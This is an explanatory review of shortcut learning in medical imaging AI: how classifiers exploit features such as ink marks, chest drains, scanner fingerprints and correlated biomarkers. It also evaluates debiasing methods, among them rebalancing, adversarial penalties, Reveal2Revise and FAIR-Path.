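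Researchers measure how much a biased feature hurts a classifier's performance by looking for cases in which the feature and the disease don't occur together. Some test the same lesion with and without the feature, or compare patients who have the feature with patients who don't. Others train a network on data in which the feature accompanies the disease, then test the network on data in which it doesn't.

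### Ink, hospitals and chest drains

In 2019, Winkler and colleagues tested a skin classifier on the same moles with and without ink marks, so the ink is the most likely explanation for any change in the result. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* appears to describe this experiment. The classifier rated several benign moles as more suspicious when they had ink beside them, and its specificity fell significantly. If a clinic had relied on these results, healthy patients with marked moles might have had needless biopsies.

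Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied a change of hospital. They took 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions, trained networks on different combinations of them, and tested the networks on patients from other hospitals. Performance varied, as the title indicates. If pneumonia is more common at one training hospital than at another, a network can lower its loss by recognising the hospital. It would then tend to raise false alarms at the hospital with more pneumonia and miss cases at the other. But a drop in performance at a new hospital doesn't identify the cause, as Bolelli and colleagues' results in Modena showed.

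The drop in performance is clearer for collapsed lungs. In a pneumothorax, air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. After diagnosing one, doctors often insert a tube called a chest drain to let the air out. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), Oakden-Rayner and colleagues point out that most of the pneumothorax X-rays they studied show a drain. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026), Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues report that network's AUC as 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. An AUC of 0.940 means the network puts about 6% of pairs of diseased and healthy patients in the wrong order, compared with 23% at 0.770.

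The network is therefore most likely to miss the condition in patients who haven't been treated yet. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues note that patients with a drain are at much less risk of harm from the condition. If a hospital installed the network to catch cases that doctors had missed, the network would perform worst on those cases, while the overall AUC would mostly reflect patients whose doctors had already diagnosed them.

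Drains can also make a classifier less accurate for one sex. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) examined a previously reported gap between men and women in pneumothorax detection. Women and men in the data had drains at different rates, and with that natural mix, the difference in performance was significant (p < 0.001). After the researchers balanced the two groups by drain, the difference was no longer significant (p > 0.1). They conclude that the drain shortcut caused a large part of the gap. A small difference may remain, but the drains are a more specific explanation than anything about men's and women's lungs.

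DeGrave and colleagues tested COVID-19 networks that looked accurate on data like their training data but failed at new hospitals. They blame the way developers had collected the X-rays, which they call a "nearly ideal scenario" for learning shortcuts, and add that developers have collected CT scans and images of other diseases the same way. If the infected patients come from one group of hospitals and the healthy ones from another, any difference in equipment predicts the diagnosis. At a new hospital, the network may then clear an infected patient whose X-ray resembles those from the healthy group, or flag a healthy patient whose X-ray resembles those from the infected group.

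This problem does not affect every COVID-19 collection equally. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that were each built to detect a single image property, such as sharpness or contrast. These networks could tell infected from uninfected patients in COVIDx, an open collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. Those three may still contain other kinds of shortcuts.

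### Inferring a mutation from its usual companion

Ink and drains are visible objects that a person can name. In recent work on cancer slides, the misleading feature is harder to separate because it is a property of the tumour itself.

A biomarker is a measurable property of a tumour that helps doctors choose a treatment. Laboratories usually identify biomarkers with molecular tests, which take time and money. Developers hope that a network could infer them from the stained tissue slides that pathologists already examine. *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images* (Dawood, Branson and colleagues, 2026) investigated how such networks get their answers. The study covered 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial (womb lining) cancer, according to Nature Biomedical Engineering's *Peer Review File* (2026).

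One example is BRAF, a gene that helps control cell growth. Colorectal cancers with a BRAF mutation often also have microsatellite instability (MSI), a sign that the tumour's cells no longer repair copying errors in their DNA. Tumours without MSI, called microsatellite-stable, rarely have the mutation. A network trained only on BRAF labels can therefore lower its loss by recognising tissue with MSI, even if it never detects any visible effect of the mutation.

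Some invented numbers show how well this could work. Suppose 1,000 patients have colorectal cancer:

| | BRAF mutation | No BRAF mutation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High MSI | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Microsatellite-stable | 40 | 810 | 850 |

A network that recognised MSI perfectly and knew nothing about BRAF would flag everyone in the top row. It would find 60 of the 100 mutations and wrongly flag only 90 of the 900 patients without one, for an AUC of 0.75. To see where that figure comes from, pair each patient who has the mutation with each patient who doesn't. The AUC is then an average over pairs with the same MSI status and pairs with different MSI status:

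$$AUC = w_{\text{same}} A_{\text{same}} + w_{\text{diff}} A_{\text{diff}}$$

Each $w$ is a share of the pairs, and each $A$ is the proportion of those pairs that the network ranks correctly, with ties counting half. In 42% of the pairs, the two patients have the same MSI status and the network can only tie them, so $A_{\text{same}}$ is 0.5. In the other 58%, it ranks 93% correctly. A test on patients who all have high MSI would contain only same-status pairs, so the AUC would fall to 0.5. The overall AUC would also be 0.5 in a hospital where the mutation was equally common in both groups.

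Confusing the two biomarkers matters because they call for different drugs. High MSI predicts that a tumour will respond to immunotherapy such as pembrolizumab, while doctors treat the common BRAF mutation with drugs that block the BRAF protein, combined with other drugs. In the example, the network would suggest BRAF drugs for 90 patients who lack the mutation and miss 40 who have it. The ASCO Post's *Research Suggests AI Pathology Models May Take Unreliable 'Shortcuts'* quotes the article's warning that such confusion "would misguide treatment selection".

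The link between BRAF and MSI is partly biological, so this is a borderline case of a biased feature. But the number of patients with each combination also depends on whom a study recruits. Even if the link were the same everywhere, a doctor choosing between two drugs would need a test that distinguishes the biomarkers.

### How far accuracy fell within subgroups

Dawood and colleagues report that the AUC for BRAF fell substantially among patients with the same MSI status, and that the AUC for MSI fell in the same way among patients with the same BRAF status. In their replies to the reviewers, they give figures for a similar problem with TP53, a gene that normally stops damaged cells from dividing. In this case the companion feature is tumour grade, a pathologist's rating of how abnormal the tumour looks.

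They trained classifiers on endometrial cancers from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public American collection, and also tested them on a second collection called CPTAC. One classifier was a logistic regression for a single biomarker and the other a small network that predicts several at once. Both started from image measurements made by TITAN, a large network whose developers had trained it on 330,000 slides and their pathology reports. These are the AUCs for TP53:

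| | TCGA, all patients | TCGA, high grade only | CPTAC, all patients | CPTAC, high grade only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Multi-biomarker network | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.60 |

Restricting the test to high-grade tumours lowered performance by 0.06 to 0.09 in the original collection, so grade accounted for part of the performance, but the classifiers were still well above chance. Testing on CPTAC lowered it more. Dawood and colleagues attribute this drop to a different relationship between grade and mutation in the two collections. TP53 mutations are more frequent in high-grade tumours in TCGA but less frequent in them in CPTAC.

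That explanation can't account for everything in the table. All patients in the "high grade only" columns have the same grade, so a classifier can't use grade to rank them, and AUC doesn't depend on how common a mutation is. Yet the logistic regression's AUC still fell from 0.77 to 0.53 among high-grade patients. An earlier classifier's AUC fell from 0.70 to 0.36, which is worse than random scoring. Perhaps the "high grade" category is so broad that its tumours still differ in how abnormal they look. Differences in staining or in other mutations could also contribute, and a small test group can produce a low AUC by chance.

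One reviewer objected that differences between the patient populations might explain the results. In response, Dawood and colleagues repeated a breast cancer analysis in 717 White patients. The AUC for the oestrogen receptor, which determines whether hormone treatment is likely to work, was 0.85 overall and 0.66 among the lowest-grade tumours. Differences between racial groups therefore aren't the only cause of the drop. However, most low-grade breast cancers have the receptor, so the 0.66 is probably based on few patients without it.

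They also trained a separate classifier for each grade, so that none could learn the difference between grades. For TP53 in breast cancer, the AUC was 0.84 for a classifier trained on all grades and about 0.73 for those trained on a single grade. The single-grade classifiers each had fewer patients to learn from, so we shouldn't attribute all of the drop of about 0.11 to grade.

University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* reports that on some tasks the networks scored just over 80%, while tumour grade alone, which pathologists already assign, scored around 75%. The university calls these accuracy scores, but the study mainly reports AUCs. If these are also AUCs, grade alone achieves about five-sixths of the networks' advantage over chance. This doesn't prove that the networks use grade, because two predictors can do equally well with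 different information. But together with the falls in the networks' scores within each grade, it suggests that much of the information they provide is already in the pathologist's report.

Another reviewer asked why an oncologist would accept a prediction that is 90% accurate when a standard laboratory test can give the answer directly. Dawood and colleagues agree that the networks shouldn't replace molecular tests, and suggest using them to decide which patients to test first, or when there is too little tissue for a molecular test. Testing every flagged patient would correct the false alarms, but not the misses if the patients the network clears are never tested. In the BRAF example, the 40 overlooked patients could go without a treatment, whereas the 90 wrongly flagged patients would lose only some time.

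### Scanners that give away the answer

The slides come from real collections, where a feature rarely matches the diagnosis perfectly. In *SpurBreast*, Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025) deliberately created a perfect match to see which features a network would use. They started with breast MRI scans from more than 900 patients at Duke University, all of whom had cancer. Each scan consists of about 250 flat images, or slices, and the networks had to classify each slice by whether it contained tumour.

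In one experiment, Won and colleagues took every slice with a tumour from scans made on a 1.5-tesla machine and every slice without one from scans made on a 3-tesla machine. The validation slices, which they used to choose the best version of each network, followed the same pattern. The test slices came from 150 other patients, with no such link. They repeated the procedure with other features, and with two kinds of network, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. The table gives accuracy, the share of slices classified correctly, with ResNet-50 first:

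| Feature linked to tumour in training | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (150 training patients) | 71%, 75% | 77%, 79% |
| Scanner's field strength | 99%, 99% | 52%, 55% |
| Image upright or flipped | 100%, 100% | 52%, 52% |
| Ethnicity | 85%, 81% | 72%, 71% |
| Menopause | 85%, 71% | 71%, 69% |
| Planned surgery | 70%, 75% | 74%, 77% |

When the scanner's field strength predicted the label in the training data, the networks learned almost nothing else, labelling 1.5-tesla slices as tumour and 3-tesla slices as clear. People could not tell the two kinds of image apart by eye, so a radiologist looking through the training data would not have seen the bias. A network with this rule would miss every tumour in a hospital with only 3-tesla machines and flag every healthy slice in one with only 1.5-tesla machines. Won and colleagues repeated the field-strength and orientation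 experiments ten more times with different patients, with similar results.

Ethnicity, menopause and type of surgery also matched the labels perfectly in training, but they reduced performance much less than the scanner did. Networks trained on the surgery data came within three percentage points of the networks without a planted link, and the ethnicity networks came within eight. Some of the ethnicity networks' loss may be due to their smaller training set, which had 4,974 images, compared with 6,490 for the smallest set without a link. The scanner probably had a larger effect because it leaves a trace throughout the image that is easier to learn than a tumour, whereas a slice contains only faint evidence of what surgery a patient will have. A perfect statistical link in a dataset is therefore not enough to make a network depend on a feature.

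Won and colleagues' design exaggerates the risk from scanners, because no hospital would collect all its tumours on one machine and all its healthy tissue on another. Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) studied a weaker link between scanner and diagnosis in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*. Photoacoustic imaging sends pulses of laser light into tissue and records the sound waves the tissue gives off as it absorbs the light. It can show how much oxygen the blood carries, so it may help diagnose peripheral artery disease, in which narrowed arteries reduce the blood supply to the limbs.

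Bender and colleagues examined four machines of the same make and model. Each left its own marks on the images, such as streaks from broken sensors and ring-shaped noise. After they corrected the images for these faults, a network could still tell two of the machines apart with an AUC of 1.0. When they gave it only a patch of tissue three millimetres square, about 1% of the picture, the AUC was 0.98 using all the laser's wavelengths and 0.74 using only one. A developer who had corrected the visible faults would probably have assumed the problem was solved.

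They then trained networks to detect the disease. They set the strength of the link between machine and disease using the phi coefficient, which is 0 when there is no link and 1 or −1 when the link is perfect. They trained one group of networks at −0.5. If half the patients were ill and each machine had scanned half of all the patients, one machine would have scanned 75% of the ill patients and 25% of the healthy ones. Hospitals could easily produce a link of this strength, for example if a vascular clinic used one machine and a screening programme another.

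These networks did well when the test patients had the same link or a stronger one, but their AUC fell steadily as the link weakened and then reversed. Networks trained without the link performed about equally well in every test. The networks trained with it tended to call patients on one machine ill and patients on the other healthy. Specificity differed by 50 percentage points between the machines (95% confidence interval 19 to 75), so healthy people scanned on the first machine received many more false alarms. Sensitivity was 31 points lower on the second machine, which would leave more ill patients there undiagnosed, but the confidence interval for that difference reached zero. The intervals are wide because little photoacoustic data exists, so the size of the harm is uncertain. The steady fall in AUC is still strong evidence that the networks used the machine as a cue.

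### Shortcuts in vision-language models

Developers increasingly train medical networks on images together with radiologists' reports. These vision-language models learn from far more data than older classifiers, so a shortcut in any one dataset might matter less.

MedCLIP is a model of this kind for chest X-rays. Pedersen and colleagues (2026) kept its image-reading network fixed and trained simple classifiers on its internal values, using 69,625 X-rays from a public American collection, NIH-CXR14. The final classifier detected pneumothorax with an AUC of 0.840 among patients with a chest drain and 0.812 among patients without one. This 0.028 gap is about a sixth of the 0.17 gap in Oakden-Rayner's earlier network, so relying on the drain seems to have harmed MedCLIP's performance very little.

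The two gaps may not measure the same thing. Suppose a classifier adds 0.2 to the score of every X-ray that shows a drain. If all the patients have drains, their ranking doesn't change, so the AUC stays the same however much the classifier relies on drains. This reliance can lower the AUC only when patients who have a collapsed lung and no drain are compared with patients who have a drain and no collapsed lung. Neither of MedCLIP's two figures includes such pairs. The older comparison probably did not separate the patients without a collapsed lung by drain, since *Slicing Through Bias* notes that drain annotations for them were not available. In that case, relying on drains could raise the AUC directly.

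MedCLIP's overall AUC of 0.839 includes the mixed pairs. Based on the group sizes, the average AUC for these pairs is about 0.85. That average is consistent with little reliance on drains, but also with an AUC of 0.95 when the patient with the collapsed lung has the drain and 0.64 when the other patient has it. The lower figure would apply to the people at most risk, and readers could not detect it from the published averages.

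The drain labels are another weakness. A computer program assigned them for patients without pneumothorax. Pedersen and colleagues singled out five unusual images, and three showed a drain despite being labelled as having none. Such errors mix images with and without drains, which tends to make a gap between the two groups look smaller. The researchers also measured how the classifiers' confidence changed from layer to layer. For pneumothorax, it rose in the later layers, a pattern earlier research had associated with small, local shortcuts. This doesn't show that the network used the drain, because a collapsed lung is also a local sign.

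Pedersen and colleagues also cite a test of six models related to MedCLIP, all of which did better on X-rays with drains. Size and training on text have evidently not removed the problem. The evidence on whether MedCLIP uses the make of X-ray machine is mixed. In the Spanish PadChest collection, it detected enlarged hearts with an AUC of 0.917 on one maker's machines and 0.893 on another's, and its confidence showed no pattern typical of a shortcut. For pneumothorax in the same collection, confidence rose early in the network, a pattern that earlier research had associated with shortcuts spread across the whole image, such as scanner noise. This is weak evidence, because only four of the test X-rays from one maker's machines showed a pneumothorax.

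Larger vision-language models, which can answer written questions about an image, also have failures that average accuracy hides. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested general and medical models and found that performance dropped drastically for particular findings. The researchers gave every demographic group the same mix of findings and labels, so a difference in case mix could not explain the result. They repeated the main test on X-rays in which a radiologist had outlined each collapsed lung, which makes wrong labels a less likely cause. These results do not establish that the models used shortcuts, because a model can also fail on a finding it never learned to recognise.

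Vision-language models can also pick up misleading cues from the text that accompanies an image. The title of *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) states one version of this concern. If a question mentions that a patient has a fever and a cough, a model might answer "pneumonia" without using the X-ray. *MC-CXR* (2026) is a benchmark for a related problem, in which surrounding context disrupts a model's reading of an X-ray. A hospital would need to vary both the text and the image to find out what an answer depends on.

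### When a failure matters little

A drop in accuracy among some patients does not always threaten their health. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also studied MURA, a collection of bone and joint X-rays, where average results hid worse performance on degenerative disease, the gradual wear that comes with age. They consider this failure unlikely to matter in a clinic. Such wear is rarely an unexpected or important finding, and it seldom leads to sudden complications. A patient whose report omits it will usually receive the same care. By contrast, a missed pneumothorax can become an emergency within hours.

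The coloured patches in the ISIC archive are probably another shortcut that would barely reduce a classifier's performance in a clinic that doesn't use patches. Rieger and colleagues' ordinary network did almost as well on images without patches as a network trained only on such images.

### From wrong outputs to injured patients

All these experiments tested classifiers on stored images, and no doctor used the results to treat a patient, so the experiments document wrong outputs rather than injuries. In a clinic, a wrong output may do no harm, because a radiologist may notice the collapsed lung anyway or a laboratory may test for the mutation. It may also do more harm than the experiments suggest if a doctor trusts the classifier over their own correct first impression.

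Some failures never affected patients because the classifiers were never deployed. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* cites a systematic review, done a year into the COVID-19 pandemic, that found a lack of clinically usable imaging models. It names shortcut learning as a major reason, with models relying on cues such as the patient's position or text printed on the image. In that case, the shortcuts wasted developers' time and money.

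Device recalls and adverse-event reports are poorly suited to showing whether a classifier already on the market has injured patients by relying on a shortcut. A hospital that reports a missed melanoma knows that the classifier cleared the patient, but it has no reason to suspect that a ruler in the photograph, or the lack of one, caused the error. To trace the error to a shortcut, someone would have to recover the original photograph, edit only the suspected feature and run the same version of the classifier again. A short report of a wrong result doesn't contain what an investigator would need to do this.

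A single clinic also sees too few melanomas to detect the problem. In the earlier example of scales drawn beside moles, the classifier missed six of every twenty melanomas instead of three. A classifier whose sensitivity was still 85% would miss six or more of twenty about 7% of the time by chance. Even a clinic that eventually learned of every missed melanoma could not be confident that anything had changed. It would need to combine its results with those of other clinics, and by then some patients would have gone years without treatment.

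Studies after a device's release can do better because the investigators establish the correct diagnosis for every patient. Miller, Stapelberg and colleagues (2025), in *Market-approved convolutional neural network tasked with classifying skin lesions*, evaluated a commercially available melanoma classifier in Australian primary care clinics. A study like this can count the melanomas a classifier misses in ordinary practice. To attribute those misses to a shortcut, the investigators would also have to record which photographs contained ink, rulers or patches and compare the errors with and without each one.

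Lunde's search showed that very few devices have had any evaluation of their effect on patients' health, so a lack of documented injuries would be weak evidence that shortcuts are harmless in use. The laboratory results are equally weak evidence of how many people shortcuts have hurt, since that number depends on how often the feature changes in real clinics and how often doctors correct the resulting mistakes.

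## Whether retraining removes the reliance

A developer who learns that a skin classifier relies on coloured patches can try to retrain it so that patches no longer affect its scores, which is called debiasing. Debiasing methods change the training images, add a penalty to the loss, or alter the network's intermediate values. In published experiments, these methods usually reduce a network's reliance on a feature the developer has named, and sometimes remove nearly all of it. They do much less to reduce reliance on features that nobody has named.

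### Changing the training data

The simplest retraining method is rebalancing. Suppose an archive has chest X-rays of 500 men and 500 women, and 475 of the men but only 25 of the women have fluid around the lungs. A network can get 95% of the labels right by recognising the patient's sex. The developer can rebalance the archive by showing the network the 25 women with fluid and the 25 men without it 19 times as often as everyone else. Each of the four combinations of sex and diagnosis then contributes 475 images, so the network can no longer lower its loss by recognising sex.

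The network now sees the same 50 patients over and over, so it may memorise them instead of learning what fluid looks like. Rebalancing is also impossible if the dataset has no examples of a particular combination of feature and diagnosis. No melanoma in Nauta and colleagues' copy of the ISIC archive had a patch, so a developer would have nothing to repeat. The developer could instead delete the patched images, which make up almost half of the benign ones, or paint over the patches. But if every painted-over picture shows a benign mole, any smudge left where the patch used to be predicts "benign" as well as the patch did. Painting over also can't remove the noise that a scanner adds to every pixel.

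Some researchers alter or replace whole images. *Drop the shortcuts* reports that image augmentation (varying the training images) improved fairness and made patients' race harder for a network to detect. *Diffusion-synthesized Chest X-rays improve fairness and diagnostic performance* reports that the AUC of one network trained on artificial X-rays differed by 0.014 between racial groups, compared with 0.030 to 0.075 for networks trained on real X-rays. The paper suggests that networks trained on artificial X-rays encode less demographic information, but the smaller gaps can't establish this, because a network can encode race and still perform equally well for every group.

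### Penalising the use of a marked region

Rieger and colleagues left the patches in the images and changed the loss instead. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, give the general form of such methods:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda L_{\text{penalty}}$$

The first term is the ordinary loss, and $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts. The developer supplies a mask $m$ for each image, which is 1 on the patch and 0 everywhere else. An older method, Right for the Right Reasons, uses this penalty, added up over the pixels:

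$$L_{\text{penalty}} = (\nabla_x \log f(x) \circ m)^2$$

The gradient $\nabla_x \log f(x)$ measures how much the logarithm of the predicted probability would change if each pixel changed slightly. Multiplying it by the mask keeps only its values for pixels in the patch, so the loss rises when those pixels affect the prediction.

A network's response to slight changes can be misleading, though. A network that gives a patched mole a 99.9% probability of being benign will barely respond to a small change in the patch's colour, even if the probability would fall to 60% without the patch. Rieger and colleagues instead use contextual decomposition, which estimates how much a whole region contributes to the output.

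The test images could show little about whether such a penalty works. Even the network trained only on images without patches scored just 0.01 higher than the ordinary network on such images, and no melanoma had a patch beside it.

This approach also requires someone to outline the patch in every image, which Pahde and colleagues describe as expensive. It doesn't work for a colour shift, which has no outline. Where ink runs across a mole, the penalty discourages the network from using that part of the mole too.

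### Making the score independent of the feature

Adversarial training can handle features that can't be outlined, such as age. The developer adds a second network, the adversary, and trains it to predict the patient's age from the classifier's internal values. The classifier's loss falls when it diagnoses correctly and rises when the adversary predicts age correctly. If training goes well, the adversary ends up predicting age no better than chance.

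Reimers and colleagues found a flaw in this penalty. If no benign moles had scales drawn beside them in the archive where 60% of melanomas do, a perfect classifier's output would help an adversary predict the scales, even if the scales had no effect on the classifier. The penalty would then push the classifier towards making mistakes. They prove that this happens whenever the dataset is biased in the way they describe and all the relationships are linear.

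They replace the requirement that the internal values $R$ be independent of the biased feature $B$ with independence among images that have the same label $L$:

$$R \perp\!\!\!\perp B \mid L$$

A perfect classifier meets this condition, so the penalty no longer conflicts with accuracy. Reimers and colleagues use the same condition to detect whether a classifier relies on a feature.

They tested the method on photographs of cats and dogs, with fur colour as the biased feature. Each training set had 2,469 images. In the most biased set, every dog had dark fur and every cat had light fur. The test images had no link between animal and fur colour. These are the accuracies, averaged over three runs:

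| Dark-furred dogs and light-furred cats in training | Ordinary training | Best older adversarial method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no bias) | 0.859 | 0.866 | 0.860 |
| 80% | 0.829 | 0.826 | 0.836 |
| 90% | 0.773 | 0.758 | 0.791 |
| 100% | 0.612 | 0.612 | 0.616 |

At 90%, the bias lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by 0.086, and the new method recovered 0.018 of that, or about a fifth. At 100%, the new method recovered almost nothing, because no training image showed whether the label referred to the animal or its fur. The older methods did worse than ordinary training at 80% and 90%, as expected from the proof.

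These small gains on pet images are weak evidence about patients. Reimers and colleagues had also tuned the method on artificial images, using an unbiased set to compare settings. A developer with only a biased archive has no such set. The coloured patches would be a harder case, because the penalty compares images with the same diagnosis, and in the ISIC archive only images of benign lesions contain patches.

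### Separating disease from sex on chest X-rays

Müller and Berens provide better evidence because they compared several methods on medical images and tested each with the misleading link reversed. One task was detecting fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays. They selected training images so that the patient's sex matched the diagnosis in 95% of them, as in the example of rebalancing.

Some of their networks split the internal values into two parts. The network reduces each X-ray to four numbers, then uses two of them ($z_1$) to predict the disease and the other two ($z_2$) to predict sex. The loss includes a penalty for any dependence $D$ between the two pairs:

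$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda D(z_1, z_2)$$

One choice for $D$ is distance correlation, which measures whether pairs of images that are far apart in $z_1$ also tend to be far apart in $z_2$. Another is mutual information, which an extra network estimates during training.

The table shows each method's AUC on test images where sex and disease had no link, and on test images where the link was the reverse of the one in training. The last column shows how often a simple program correctly predicted a patient's sex from the values used for the diagnosis. Guessing would be correct about 50% of the time.

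| Training method | AUC, no link | AUC, link reversed | Sex recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.79 | 0.46 | 85% |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 67% |
| Adversarial | 0.83 | 0.64 | 69% |
| Adversarial and rebalancing | 0.85 | 0.72 | 61% |
| Splitting, distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 76% |
| Splitting, distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 54% |
| Splitting, mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 52% |

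The ordinary network did worse than guessing when the link between sex and fluid reversed, so sex must have affected its scores more than the fluid did. Rebalancing alone fixed nearly all of this. The two best splitting methods scored only 0.01 higher than rebalancing, which is less than the variation between the five training runs. Those two methods removed more information about sex, but this may not matter for diagnosis.

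Distance correlation achieved little without rebalancing, probably for the reason that Reimers and colleagues identified. When sex and disease are linked in the training data, correct values for one depend on correct values for the other, so lowering the penalty conflicts with diagnosing correctly. Rebalancing removes this conflict by removing the link. But the mutual information method did well without rebalancing, so this can't be the whole explanation. That method took 52 minutes to train on the X-rays, compared with 3 minutes for distance correlation with rebalancing.

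A second task was to find drusen, small deposits under the retina, in eye scans to which Müller and Berens had added artificial noise. When the link between the noise and drusen was reversed, the AUC was 0.74 for ordinary training, 0.90 for rebalancing and 0.98 for distance correlation with rebalancing. The AUC of the rebalanced networks varied considerably across the five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.09. A developer who rebalances the data could therefore get a much better or worse network than the average suggests, and has to test the particular network that hospitals will use.

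The benefits were largest when the confounder and the diagnosis were very strongly linked in the training data. On the eye scans, clear improvements appeared only once the two matched in about 90% of cases, while on the chest X-rays several methods already helped at 70% to 85%. A link of 95% is plausible in real data. Müller and Berens point out that almost all the positive cases in one widely used COVID-19 collection came from a single source.

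### Reveal2Revise and the work it asks of experts

Müller and Berens knew which feature to remove and had a label for it on every image. Developers often have neither. Pahde and colleagues use a procedure called Reveal2Revise that combines the search for shortcuts with their removal:

1. A computer groups images according to which internal values contributed most to their scores, and picks out unusual groups. An expert looks at each group and decides whether what the images share is medically valid.
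2. If a group shares a ruler, the computer finds the combination of internal values that best distinguishes images with rulers from images without. This gives a direction $h$, and the score $h^\top a(x)$ measures how strongly an image's internal values $a(x)$ point that way.
3. The expert checks the images with the highest scores and corrects their labels. The computer calculates the direction again, and they repeat this until the labels stop changing.
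4. The developer retrains the network with a penalty for using that direction, or subtracts it from the internal values without any retraining.
5. The developer tests the new version and starts again if it still relies on a shortcut.

The ranking saves experts a lot of searching. It also revealed rulers and pacemakers that earlier annotators had missed. But experts still have to judge the groups, check the images and decide what the network should stop using, because an unusual group may share a rare but genuine sign of disease. Pahde and colleagues think doctors and developers should ideally do this together.

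To test the removal step, the researchers added a black circle, like the edge of a microscope's view, to a fifth of the melanoma images in a skin dataset. A network trained on the altered dataset classified 87% of ordinary test images correctly. When they added the circle to every test image, its accuracy fell to 28%, and the share of other lesions it classified as melanoma rose from 2% to 85%.

Pahde and colleagues then subtracted the circle's direction whenever an image seemed to contain a circle. Accuracy rose to 60% on images with circles and stayed at 87% on images without them. The method recovered a little over half of the lost accuracy, but a circle still made a wrong answer much more likely. The method left smaller differences in two other tests. Accuracy was 97% on ordinary pictures of the digestive tract and 92% on pictures with an added timestamp. On chest X-rays, accuracy was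 81%, but it was 76% when the researchers had brightened the images.

### Gaps between groups of patients

Some developers try to reduce differences in accuracy between patient groups without first identifying a shortcut. In December 2025, a team led by Harvard Medical School published one such method, FAIR-Path, for cancer slides. Caruso reports in *Researchers Discover Bias in AI Models That Analyze Pathology Samples* that the team tested four standard models on slides from 20 types of cancer and found unequal performance by race, gender or age in about 29% of the diagnostic tasks. For example, the models had trouble distinguishing types of lung cancer in African American patients and in men, and types of breast cancer in younger patients.

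The team traced these gaps to three causes. Some groups supplied fewer slides. Some cancers are less common in certain groups, so the models had fewer examples of them to learn from. The models also seemed to use mutations as a proxy for the type of cancer, which works less well in groups where those mutations are rare.

FAIR-Path uses contrastive learning, which trains a network to compare images. It makes the network's internal values differ more between cancers and less between groups of patients. Caruso reports that this cut the disparities by around 88%, which would shrink a gap of 10 percentage points to about 1.2. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* gives the reduction as "up to 88.5%", which would make it the best result rather than a typical one.

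Both figures measure the gaps, not the models' reliance on demographic features. A gap can close because the model has become more accurate for the group it used to serve worst, or because it has become less accurate for everyone else. To tell which happened, a hospital would need each group's accuracy before and after retraining.

A hospital would also need results from its own patients. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang and colleagues (2024) examined classifiers for X-rays, skin images and eye images, including six chest X-ray datasets from different parts of the world. Correcting demographic shortcuts closed the gaps between groups on data like the training data, but the corrected classifiers were not reliably the fairest in new settings, where classifiers that encoded less demographic information were often fairer. A small gap in the developer's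 own data is therefore poor evidence of a small gap at another hospital. The FAIR-Path team had not yet established whether its own method keeps gaps small in new settings, and Caruso writes that the team was starting to work with institutions elsewhere whose patients and practices differ.

### Features nobody has named

Most of these methods remove only the features the developer specifies. Rebalancing by sex, for example, does not stop a network from relying on scanner differences. Reveal2Revise can discover features, but it looks mainly for unusual groups of images, so it may miss a shortcut that the network uses most of the time. Pahde and colleagues saw this when they added artificial noise to half the heart recordings of one condition. The noisy recordings did not stand out as unusual, but a different analysis, which sorts a network's typical ways of reaching a diagnosis, did find them.

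In *Medical Image Debiasing by Learning Adaptive Agreement from a Biased Council*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2024) try to remove a classifier's reliance on a biased feature without labels for that feature. They assume that shortcuts are easier to learn than signs of disease, so they train a set of classifiers, the "council", to learn the easiest cues. At the same time, they train another network to agree with the council where it is right and disagree where it is wrong. If the council detects collapsed lungs from the chest drains used to treat them, it will miss untreated cases, and the second network has to learn another way to detect those.

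Luo and colleagues warn that simply giving more weight to the exceptions can teach the network the opposite shortcut, that a patient without a drain has a collapsed lung. The proof that their own method works assumes the council has learned only the biased feature. If the easiest cue is a real sign of disease, the method will push the second network away from it. They report better results than competing methods in seven scenarios, but researchers had already identified the biased feature in each.

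### Substitutes and lost information

Removing one shortcut can make a network rely more on another. While the patches identify thousands of benign moles almost perfectly, those images add little to the loss, so learning other cues would reduce it only slightly. Once a penalty makes the patches unusable, the loss on those images rises, and training will shift the network to the next easiest cue. Children's moles from one research project probably also share a camera, a style of photography and young skin, any of which could replace the patch. Müller and Berens, who removed one known confounder at a time, acknowledge that networks may switch in this way.

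Overlapping cues can also make a removal seem more successful than it was. *Mitigating Algorithmic Bias in Cancer Site Classification Models* studied a program that reads written pathology reports and works out where a cancer started. The researchers removed the internal features it shared with a program that predicts race. Performance for White, Black and Asian patients changed by at most 1.1 percentage points, and fairness measures hardly changed. The researchers found this reassuring because the shared features were mostly clinical. But the remaining features evidently held enough information to replace the removed ones, so the small change doesn't show how much information about race either set contains. Smaller racial groups had too few patients for a firm conclusion.

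Removing a biased feature can also remove information that helps patients. A network may represent a melanoma's colours and the patient's skin tone with overlapping internal values, so subtracting one damages the other. Pahde and colleagues call this "collateral damage". When they subtracted the timestamp's direction from every image of the digestive tract, accuracy on images without a timestamp was 83%. It was 97% when they subtracted the direction only from images that seemed to have a timestamp.

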